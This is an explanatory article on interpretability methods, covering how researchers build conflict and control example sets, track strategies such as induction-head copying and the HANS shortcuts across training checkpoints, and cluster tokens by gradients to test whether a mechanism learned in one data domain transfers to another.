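# Testing whether a mechanism learned in one data domain transfers to others

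## What does the test ask, and how does it work?

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. This is difficult partly because a network can reach the same answer in several ways, and a correct answer does not show which one it used. A model that completes "New York" correctly may have memorised the phrase, or it may be copying it from earlier on the page. The difference shows when the data change, because a memorised phrase does not help with text that does not contain it. Researchers can test which method a model uses by choosing examples that only one method gets right and tracking the model's score on them through training. Repeating the measurement on another kind of data, such as program code, gives some evidence of whether what the model learned in one domain also works in the other.

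### Training, loss and checkpoints

Most of these experiments concern language models. A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its computations, so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, write it as

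$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 100%, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 1%. Researchers usually report the average loss per token over a large sample of text.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights from some point in training. Researchers can load and test any checkpoint like a finished model, so they can use a series of checkpoints to trace how the model changed. A domain is a kind of data, such as web text, mathematical text or program code, on which Lee and colleagues train separate models. The source domain is the one in which a model learned something, and the target domain is another in which researchers look for the same thing.

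A strategy is a way of getting from input to answer, such as "pick the country that people write about more", and can be described without looking inside the network. A mechanism is whatever inside the network carries the strategy out. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word for the organisation of a model's internal activity, and of the operations on it, that produces a given behaviour. One strategy can have two mechanisms. For example, a model might copy names in prose with one set of components and variable names in code with another, which would look like a single skill from the outside.

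### Why an average score cannot identify a strategy

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also rejects a string if at any point more brackets have closed than opened. Half the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so the data favoured neither rule. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

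Li and colleagues then tried 1,000 conflict examples, strings like "())(" that have equal numbers of each bracket but in an invalid order. A model that counts brackets would accept these strings, while one that checks nesting would reject them. Some models accepted nearly all of them, and others rejected most. A small third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, and only those. These models cannot have used that rule on ordinary strings, since it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. A model may therefore use one strategy on familiar data and a different one elsewhere, so we shouldn't assume that a strategy seen in one domain is also used in the next.

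*Patterning* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which 100 models that differed only in their random seeds and the order of their data split in the same way. Changing the mix of training strings turned all 100 into counters, even though both rules agreed on every string used. An ordinary test score would not have shown the split or the effect of changing the mix.

Averages also dilute changes that affect only a few tokens. Suppose one token in fifty depends on some skill, and accuracy on those tokens jumps from 10% to 90%. Overall accuracy rises by 1.6 percentage points, which is easy to miss while everything else is improving too. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend scoring individual capabilities at every checkpoint to reveal transitions that the total loss hides.

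### The copying rule and the induction head

The classic case is a copying rule that predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice. At the next "Mrs", the rule predicts "Dursley", but the text continues with "Potter". Models that had just acquired the rule became worse at predicting "Potter" there.

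The obvious alternative is for the model to rely on memory and predict whatever usually follows A in text generally. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated artificial data in which some token pairs held in every sequence and others held only within one. Their small transformer learned the general pairs quickly and learned to copy the sequence-specific ones more slowly.

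A transformer needs two components to copy earlier text, as when it completes "Mrs Dursley … Mrs" with "Dursley". Its layers contain attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

1. In an earlier layer, a head at every position looks one token back and stores what it finds. The position of "Dursley" now holds its own token plus the fact that "Mrs" came just before.
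2. In a later layer, a second head starts from the final "Mrs" and searches for a position with "Mrs" stored as its predecessor. It lands on "Dursley" and raises the probability of that token.

The second head is the induction head. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because, until the first step has happened, "Dursley" and the second "Mrs" share no information that a head could use to match them. In experiments by Olsson and colleagues, single-layer models never formed induction heads.

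Ordinary text is a poor place to look for this rule because memory and copying can predict the same token, as with "York" after "New York … New". Olsson and colleagues therefore drew 25 tokens at random, leaving out the most and least common, and repeated the sequence four times. Random tokens have no usual successors, so memory doesn't help predict what comes next. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) likewise says that repetition is the only structure in its own test sequences that a model can use for prediction. In a footnote to the version of their paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Olsson and colleagues add that random tokens also rule out a simpler strategy, in which a head attends to any earlier token that could plausibly come next.

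Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use a sequence of $n = 50$ random tokens followed by one repeat. They score the second half:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_{<i}) = x_i\}.$$

Here $f(x_{<i})$ is the model's top prediction from all the tokens before position $i$, and the bold 1 equals one if that prediction is correct and zero otherwise. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a random guess is almost never correct.

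A high score is strong evidence of copying from context, but weaker evidence of the exact two-step mechanism above. The rule "repeat whatever stood fifty places back" would also score perfectly, though varying the sequence length would reveal it. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, commented on the Transformer Circuits Thread that induction heads in its two-layer models also matched two tokens at a time (after A B C … A B, they predict C). *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compares repetition after natural text with repetition that the prompt sets up as a pattern, and finds that several mechanisms can produce the same repeating output.

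Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. This now looks wrong for learning a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, at least in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled heads in 12 models and found that this ability depends mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced the ability about as little as disabling random heads. Some function-vector heads start out as induction heads, however. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short copying exercises into training text, which increased induction-head activity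 but didn't consistently improve learning from examples. The repeated-token test is therefore good at detecting copying but a poor measure of any broader ability.

### The four steps

The same reasoning works for other rules and other data.

1. Name the candidate strategies. For copying these are the usual successor of the current token, and the token that followed it earlier in the same text.
2. Choose an isolating subset, meaning examples on which only one candidate gives the right answer. Repeated random tokens are one. A more natural one would be stories about a character called Harry Lamp, with a score only for the word after the second "Harry". Memory gives "Potter" and copying gives "Lamp".
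3. Score that subset at successive checkpoints.
4. Build matching subsets in other domains and score the same checkpoints on them. In program code, the counterpart of Harry Lamp could be a variable called `userLamp`, where habit favours `userName`. The distance between the two mentions should be the same in both domains, or a difference in score may reflect difficulty instead of domain.

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They consider three strategies a model could use: pick the country with more mentions in the training text (France), go by position in the question (France, if the model favours the first name), or compare the real areas (Brazil). Going by mentions is a shortcut, a strategy that often gives the right answer but isn't the intended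 rule. It is worth learning because larger countries tend to get more mentions; the correlation between area and mentions, on logarithmic scales, is 0.62.

An isolating subset for real comparison would contain pairs in which the larger country has fewer mentions. Each pair has to appear in both orders, as in Chan and colleagues' setup, so that a model that always picks the last name scores exactly 50%. With only one order per pair, that model could score up to 100% if the larger country always came last. The test also needs a control set of comparable questions that every candidate strategy gets right, such as China against Luxembourg with China in the favoured position. A model that fails those has a more general problem. Chan and colleagues fit a regression at each checkpoint, rather than using a separate subset, to see which of the three strategies best predicts the model's choices. This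 serves the same purpose when the strategies overlap.

Checkpoints need to be close together around the time the mechanism forms. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. During that period, the gap between the loss on the 50th token of a text and the lower loss on the 500th grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints within the first billion tokens. They note that the earliest checkpoint of OLMo, an open family of models, comes after 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late to catch the transition.

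### Reading the table

The results fit in a table $A(t, d)$, the accuracy of checkpoint $t$ on the isolating subset $S_d$ of domain $d$:

$$A(t, d) = \frac{1}{|S_d|} \sum_{(x, y) \in S_d} \mathbf{1}\{f_t(x) = y\},$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the checkpoint's answer to example $x$ and $y$ is the right one. Suppose that prose is the source domain, with its Harry Lamp stories, and code is the target. The figures below are invented, and show three ways in which the code row might turn out.

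| Accuracy in % (invented numbers) | 1bn tokens | 2bn | 4bn | 8bn | 16bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose (source) | 2 | 5 | 71 | 90 | 93 |
| Code, if it rises together with prose | 1 | 4 | 66 | 88 | 91 |
| Code, if it rises later | 1 | 2 | 6 | 58 | 87 |
| Code, if it never rises | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

If both domains rise together, this suggests that one mechanism serves both, but two separate mechanisms could also appear at the same time because both depended on the same prior development. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility about their own result. The model may first learn to combine layers at that point, which would allow several abilities to emerge at once. They also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each of their large models, and with so few, a coincidence in timing is weaker evidence. A more direct check is to disable the components that do the copying in prose and see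 whether copying in code fails too.

A later rise in accuracy on code can make it look as if the model had to learn the rule a second time, even if it didn't, because accuracy counts only the top prediction. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a token can climb from last place to second without changing accuracy, and in their models accuracy rose slightly later than the other measures of copying. At 4 billion tokens, the prose mechanism might already be making `userLamp` more likely, while the model's habit of writing `userName` still keeps that name just ahead. The rank or probability of the right token would show whether this is happening.

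A code row that stays flat suggests that the mechanism is confined to prose, but the model could also simply be bad at code. A control set helps separate these explanations. It would consist of programs in which the variable really is `userName`, so that memory and copying give the same answer. If the model gets those right and still fails on `userLamp`, general weakness at code is an unlikely explanation. If it fails on both, the flat row is not evidence for or against copying.

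## How do researchers choose examples that only one strategy gets right?

The simplest way to build an isolating subset is to guess which strategies a model might use and look for examples where those strategies give different answers. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with arithmetic in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. Each of their 200 training examples gave two numbers and an answer, such as 8 and 12 with the answer 10. A model could get every answer right by adding 2 to the first number, subtracting 2 from the second, or averaging the two. For 17 and 5, however, these rules give 19, 3 and 11. After fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a specific task), Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, gave the answer from adding 2 on 65.3% of such test items and the answer from subtracting 2 on the other 34.7%, so no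 answers came from averaging, guessing or arithmetic mistakes.

Real text can also supply conflict examples. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes filtering restaurant reviews to keep positive ones that mention the ambiance and negative ones that don't. In the resulting training set of 4,038 reviews, the word "ambiance" therefore predicts the label as well as the reviewer's opinion does. The test set consists of another 4,279 reviews that break this pattern.

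It helps to list more than two candidate strategies before writing examples. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) lists six possible outcomes of training on a task: a model may learn the task, fail to learn it, memorise particular question-and-answer pairs, memorise the wording of the prompts, rely on words that happen to be associated with a domain, or rely on sentence structures that are. A shortcut that depends on the training data can also change during training. Chan and colleagues count how often each country has appeared in the training data up to each checkpoint, since the country mentioned most early on may not be the one mentioned most later.

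### The arithmetic

Suppose that a shortcut gives the right answer on 90% of the data. A model applies the true rule to a share $r$ of the items, always correctly, and the shortcut to the rest. Its overall accuracy is

$$r \cdot 1 + (1 - r) \cdot 0.9 = 0.9 + 0.1r.$$

The shortcut is always wrong on conflict examples, so accuracy on them equals $r$, the fraction of the time the model uses the rule. If conflict examples make up 10% of the test set and the shortcut is right on the rest, a model that never uses the rule still scores 90% overall, and one that uses it half the time scores 95%.

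A conflict score measures how often the model uses the rule on conflict examples. Applying that score to other examples assumes that the model uses the rule equally often on both. The bracket experiment by Li and colleagues shows that the rates may differ, since some of their models handled the conflict strings with a rule they can't have used on ordinary ones.

### HANS, a test from 2019

The 90% in this example is close to the figure in a real case. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by interpreting the passive correctly, or by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. The second method fails on "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same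 words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

McCoy and colleagues called this the lexical overlap heuristic and tested two narrower versions of it. In one, a model treats a sentence as implying any unbroken run of words within it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". In the other, it treats a sentence as implying any complete phrase or clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

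All the models had trained on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. Only 2,419 of them have the full overlap, and the shortcut is right on 2,158 of those, or 89%. The other 261 are weak evidence against the shortcut. In 133 of them, only the first sentence contains a negation, so a model could keep the shortcut and add a second one for negation.

The test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs. For each of the three shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. The pairs where the shortcuts work form the control half, and the others form the conflict half. BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test, at least 95% on each part of the control half, and 16%, 4% and 16% on the three parts of the conflict half. The three older models scored 11% or less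 on each conflict part.

Researchers still use HANS. Gao and colleagues tested two newer models on it after fine-tuning them on a small part of MNLI. The BERT figures below are averages over the three shortcuts.

| Model | Ordinary test | HANS, control half | HANS, conflict half |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (tested 2019) | 84% | 97% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (tested 2026) | 92% | 99.9% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (tested 2026) | 93% | 99% | 45% |

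The newer models do much better on the conflict half, but the gap between the two halves is still over 50 points. Scores vary a lot for models that researchers prompt without fine-tuning. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), GPT-4 scored between 61% and 100% on tests of the same three shortcuts, and the older GPT-3.5 scored between 9% and 97%, depending on the test and the prompt.

### What a score of 50% can mean

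In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training was almost always right on the control half of HANS but scored between 1% and 10% on the three conflict parts. Its overall score of 52%, which is close to chance, hid this very consistent use of a shortcut.

A score of 50% on the conflict examples alone is also ambiguous. Take questions with two possible answers, such as which of two countries is larger, and ask each one in both orders. Three quite different models would all get half of the conflict questions right:

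| Model | Conflict accuracy | Control accuracy | Conflict pairs right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true rule on half of the pairs and the shortcut on the others | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Always picks the last name | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The control set separates the first model from the other two, and asking in both orders separates those two from each other. The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how often a model uses each strategy. Let $r$ be the share of questions on which it uses the true rule, $s$ the share on which it uses the shortcut and $g$ the share on which it guesses, with $r + s + g = 1$. Accuracy on conflict examples is then $A = r + g/2$, and accuracy on the control set is $C = r + s + g/2$. Solving for the shares gives

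$$s = C - A, \qquad r = A + C - 1.$$

For Llama 3.1 8B on HANS, this puts the shortcut's share at about 61% and the true rule's at 39%, with almost no guessing. The estimate is accurate only if the shares of the shortcut, the true rule and guessing are the same in both sets and there is no fourth strategy. On HANS, a general bias towards "yes" would produce the same results as the shortcut, because the right answer is "yes" throughout the control half and "no" throughout the conflict half. This bias can't fully explain BERT's results, because BERT could not have reached 84% on the ordinary test by always answering "yes".

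Questions with more than two possible answers make this easier, because the shortcut can lead to a different wrong answer than other mistakes do. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues give a model worked examples whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, in that order, and then ask for 68 − 60. A model that continues the series outputs 4, and one that subtracts outputs 8. An answer of 7 would suggest poor arithmetic instead.

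Wrong answers can also help researchers choose between explanations that the test wasn't designed to separate. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) taught models an arbitrary animal for each continent, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia, using some places and holding back others. If a model then gives Munich a zebra, it has in effect placed Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze compared these implied continents with the original model's own answers about where places are, and with the output of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the answer off the model's internal activity. The implied continents matched the probe's top choices more often than the original model's answers, which suggests that the errors came from how the model stored the facts rather than from facts it would have stated wrongly.

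As with `userLamp` and `userName`, accuracy can miss progress that shows up in the probabilities. To measure that progress, researchers can subtract the probability of the shortcut's answer from that of the right answer. It is best to check both probabilities too, because the difference is zero whether a model gives each answer 1% or 50%, and a model that gives each 1% has probably not processed the question correctly.

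### How many examples are enough?

A score on a sample of $n$ independent items has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true accuracy. For 200 items and a true accuracy of 50%, this comes to

$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 200} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so a score of 50% is compatible with anything from 43% to 57%. At 90% accuracy the margin narrows to about 4 points either way. Getting it down to 2 points at 50% takes about 2,400 items.

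The test items have to be conflict examples, which only one strategy gets right. If a researcher draws 200 items at random from data in which 10% are conflict examples, only about 20 of them help distinguish the strategies, and the margin of error grows to 22 percentage points. Items from a single template also tend to succeed or fail together, so 1,000 of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent items.

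Adding test items does not reduce the variation between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. On one type of conflict example in HANS, where the second sentence swaps subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctor"), they ranged from 0% to 66%. With 1,000 items of that type, sampling error is about 3 points at most, so nearly all of this spread reflects differences between the models. One model's conflict score may therefore be a poor predictor of the score of another model trained in the same way.

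### Making the training data ambiguous

HANS tests what a model learned from an existing dataset, in which a few examples contradict the shortcut. Researchers have more control if they make the training data ambiguous themselves. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) pairs four grammatical features with five surface features to create 20 such tasks. In one task, every training sentence in the first class has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while sentences in the second class have neither. The test sentences have one feature without the other.

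Warstadt and colleagues score each model from 1, if it always follows the grammatical feature, to −1, if it always follows the surface feature. A score of 0 is as ambiguous as 50% accuracy, so they also run control tasks in which only one feature varies. They discarded the results of any model that couldn't learn one of the features in isolation, because such a model can't be said to prefer the other.

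The researchers tested versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, that had first been trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words of general text. They also tested the public version, which had been trained on about 30 billion. Most of the models passed most of the control tasks, even those trained on little text. But with fully ambiguous data, only the public version relied on the grammatical feature at all regularly, and it still often relied on the surface one.

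Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to that rule between 0.1% and 0.3%. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never fully switched. In one task, the public version needed 10 such sentences in 10,000.

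A model can thus detect a feature long before it uses it instead of a shortcut. When a checkpoint fails on conflict examples, the mechanism for the true rule may be missing, or it may be present but overridden by the shortcut. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by using the control tasks.

### Which feature wins?

The outcome in these tasks also depended on the competing surface feature. The models had little tendency to use sentence length but a strong tendency to use capital letters at the start of each word. In 2026, researchers measured this tendency across 37 features of text, including language, tone, the presence of code, and whether the text contains lies.

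Researchers trained classifiers on pairs of features that always coincided in the training data. For example, one class was program code with Spanish text and the other was English prose. They then tested the classifiers on Spanish prose and English code to see which feature each had learned. In this example, the classifier had learned language. They repeated this for 663 pairs, each in both possible combinations, using Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

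The researchers measured how strongly a classifier followed one feature over the other in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels. They found that they could give each feature $i$ a single number $s_i$, its strength, so that

$$\text{margin of } i \text{ over } j \approx s_i - s_j.$$

Chess ratings work the same way. When the researchers left out one pair of features and calculated the strengths from the remaining pairs, the stronger feature won the omitted contest 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for linear probes.

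Features that mark the whole text, such as its language or the use of digits in place of letters, were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice, flattery and references to being an AI were among the weakest. One classifier trained to separate emotional falsehoods from neutral truths later sorted texts by tone, even when every sentence of the neutral text was false. This is a problem for anyone who trains a lie classifier on data in which the lies also share a style.

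A feature's strength depends partly on the training method and sometimes on how features are paired. For linear probes, strength closely tracked how far the feature shifts the model's average internal activity, but this relationship was much weaker for fine-tuned models. When the training data paired confident with happy and hedged with sad, the fine-tuned model learned mood, but when the pairings were reversed, it learned confidence. Telling the model in the prompt which feature to use usually helped after fine-tuning but made little difference to probes.

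When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every text the same label. Such a model matches each feature's label on half of the conflict examples, so without a control set it would look like an even mix of the two strategies.

The researchers also tried adding examples that fit only the weaker feature, as Warstadt and colleagues had done. They found that the number of these examples mattered, not their share of the data. Varying the percentage in a training set of fixed size can't separate the two, because both change together. The details warrant some caution because AI tools wrote much of the code and nobody reviewed it closely. The researchers think their overall account has around an 80% chance of being correct.

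### Are conflict examples simply harder?

Conflict examples are often unusual in other ways. They may be longer, use rarer words or need more careful reading, and a model could fail them for any of these reasons without using the suspected shortcut. The best control for these differences is to use matched pairs of examples that differ only in whether the shortcut works.

The passive sentences in HANS come close to that ideal. In both halves, the first sentence has the same form, such as "The senators were helped by the managers". The second sentence is "The managers helped the senators" in the control half and "The senators helped the managers" in the conflict half. Both versions have the same length and words, and both require the same knowledge of the passive. BERT got 100% of the control examples right and 0% of the conflict examples, a difference that neither length nor rare words can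 explain.

McCoy and colleagues also chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model couldn't reject a sentence for being absurd. Where an example depended on how a verb behaves, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction. Finally, they gave part of HANS to 95 people recruited online, who got 76% correct, compared with 92% for people tested on MNLI in an earlier study. The participants did about equally well on the control half (75%) and the conflict half (77%), so their difficulty wasn't concentrated in the examples that BERT failed.

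Warstadt and colleagues generated their sentences in sets of eight, covering every combination of the grammatical feature, the surface feature and two groups of templates. Each set includes sentences from the new templates on which both features agree, to test whether unfamiliar templates alone cause errors. In the feature-strength experiments, both classes covered the same topics and the test texts had similar lengths. Length predicted the winning feature only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

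Matching matters even more when comparing domains. Wen and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to use a shortcut on long film reviews than on short ones because long reviews contain more words like "happy" and "sad". A model could therefore appear to use different strategies in two domains when only the length of the texts differs.

The one difference that perfect matching can't remove is that conflict examples combine features the model has rarely or never seen together. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, deal with this by varying the training data and keeping the test item fixed. For example, green objects might be "daxes" and purple ones "feps", with a green circle as the test item.

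- If training shows green diamonds and purple circles, colour and shape are equally good guides, and the answer shows which one the model prefers.
- If training shows only diamonds, in both colours, the circle is new but colour is the only guide. A model that fails here has trouble with new shapes, or never learned the colours.
- If training adds purple circles to those diamonds, shape is no longer a reliable guide, since diamonds come in both classes. A model with a simple colour rule should still answer "dax".

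Neural networks tended to do worse in the third case than in the second. Dasgupta and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks judge partly by overall resemblance to the training examples, and the green circle resembles the purple ones. An error on a conflict example may therefore come from such resemblance rather than from a shortcut that the model applies everywhere.

Another check is to train the model on some conflict examples and see whether it can learn them. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on every part of HANS, so it was able to learn them. But it could have learned the templates instead of the rule, and the results were mixed when they left some sentence types out of the added data. On sentences beginning with words like "probably", BERT improved from 8% to 84% without having seen that type in training.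 On pairs where the first sentence is passive and does imply the second, it fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained passives that don't imply the second sentence, and BERT had probably learned to answer "no" whenever it saw a passive.

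## Can such a subset be found without guessing the strategy first?

The tests so far start with a guess about what a model might be doing, and that guess can miss a strategy, such as the opening-bracket rule that a few of Li and colleagues' models followed. Several methods sort the data automatically, either by how the model learns each example or by which examples it gets wrong. These methods can find groups that nobody thought of, but a researcher still has to work out what the examples in a group have in common and then test that idea.

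### Grouping tokens by their gradients

The gradient of the loss on a token is a list with one number for each weight in the model, giving how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) reasoned that if a model uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, the gradients for those tokens should point in similar directions. They sorted tokens in three steps.

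1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ for each token $i$. They left out the weights that convert tokens into and out of the model's internal form, since these may mostly reflect which tokens are involved.
2. Compare every pair of gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
3. Apply spectral clustering. This treats the tokens as a network in which similar tokens have strong links, and divides the network into a chosen number of groups while cutting as few strong links as possible.

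The similarity in the second step is

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\| \, \|g_j\|}.$$

This takes a lot of computing resources for large models, so Michaud and colleagues used the smallest model in Pythia, an open family of language models. It has 19 million weights, not counting the layers that convert between tokens and vectors. They chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a loss under 0.1 nats, which means it gave each correct token a probability above 90%. They then divided these tokens into 400 clusters.

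Many but not all of the clusters made sense. In one, the model continued numbered sequences, and the correct number varied. In most clusters, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a consistent reason. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one cluster held "time" after "Once upon a" and another held commas after phrases like "A few moments later".

Even a cluster that makes sense may not isolate a single strategy. Another cluster from the story model contained nouns that had appeared earlier in the text, such as "flower" as the continuation of "Lily rode her bike past the sun…" in a story that had already mentioned a sunflower. Copying predicts "flower" here, but memory could too, because "sunflower" is a common word. To separate copying from memory, a researcher would have to write new stories, perhaps about a sundial. Choosing only tokens that the model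 predicts confidently probably makes this problem worse, because several strategies often agree on those tokens.

Putting each token in a single cluster also assumes that its prediction depends on one skill, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". The assumption comes from their broader theory, the quantization model. In this theory, a network learns a long list of separate skills, or quanta, starting with the most frequently useful, and it either has a skill or lacks it. Suppose that the $k$-th skill matters for a share $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of tokens, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by a fixed amount. After $n$ skills, the loss that the model could still remove is proportional to

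$$\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha} \quad \text{(approximately)}.$$

This curve is smooth even though models learn each skill suddenly. Michaud and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in an artificial task with 500 subtasks. But in real text, Pythia models' predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at one. If the theory is right, predicting most tokens must require several skills. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that learning may instead be gradual.

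They also left out many of the tokens that the model could predict by copying, partly because such tokens are very common and partly because the method had trouble grouping them in early experiments. The trouble with grouping is a bad sign, since copying is one of the mechanisms researchers understand best. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes more generally that the quanta found this way often don't correspond to skills people can interpret.

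A newer method, *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026), drops the one-skill assumption. It writes each example's gradient as a sum of a few shared components, or atoms, so one example can belong to several groups. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, on 5,000 instructions with responses and extracted 500 atoms. The clearest atoms corresponded to types of task, such as arithmetic or grammar correction, rather than topics, such as science or history. This is encouraging for comparisons across domains, because a group that spans several topics must share something other than subject matter. But only 43 of the 500 atoms had a coherence (the average cosine similarity between the gradients of an atom's top 20 examples) above 0.1. Rosser regards the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures.

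### Splitting the loss into directions

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) deal with tokens that need several skills by tracking each token's loss through training. Their method, POLCA, splits every change in that loss into contributions from different directions in weight space. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to the weights, such as raising one and lowering two others.

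Between two checkpoints, training moves the weights from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. For an example $x$ and a set of directions $b$, POLCA approximates the change in loss as

$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_{b} \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \, \langle b, \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t\rangle,$$

plus a correction for curvature that was small in practice. In each term, the first factor is the slope of the loss on $x$ in direction $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved that way. If the loss falls by 0.2 along one direction and rises by 0.2 along another, the ordinary loss curve stays flat, but the separate terms reveal both changes.

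Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions in which the average loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints, and kept those along which it fell over training as a whole. They added up each example's changes in loss along a direction to get a curve, then clustered examples with similar curves. Because they did this separately for each direction, a token could belong to several clusters.

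They first tried the method on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers, where they knew which digits needed a carried 1. In 346 + 278, for example, the tens digit needs the 1 from 6 + 8. When they clustered the ordinary loss curves, digits that needed a carry made up at most 51% of any cluster, compared with 97% of the best POLCA cluster.

Random directions also produced a cluster with 90% carries, so a pure cluster does not show that its direction is specially connected to the skill. The choice of directions mattered more for detecting late changes. With the chosen directions, 36% of clusters had a sudden change after the average loss had levelled off, compared with 3% for random ones. The purity figures describe the best cluster out of many. Kangaslahti and colleagues could identify that cluster only because they knew which digits needed a carry, and ordinary text has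 no such labels.

The English experiment followed 12,600 tokens from Wikipedia through the training of a model with 40 million parameters. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained appositives, noun phrases that rename the noun before them, like "the capital" in "Paris, the capital". Along the same direction, the loss on similar phrases that weren't appositives, such as items in a list, moved the opposite way. The model may have been learning to distinguish the two constructions, improving on one partly at the expense of the other.

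These groups changed suddenly along their directions while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly. Clustering the ordinary loss curves revealed sudden changes only very early in training, and just one relatively simple skill, completing multi-token nouns. The names of the POLCA groups are less certain than their curves because Kangaslahti and colleagues labelled clusters automatically by part of speech, then refined the labels by hand after reading the ten examples closest to the centre. A label may fit the rest of a cluster less well.

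### Finding the data that a component has adapted to

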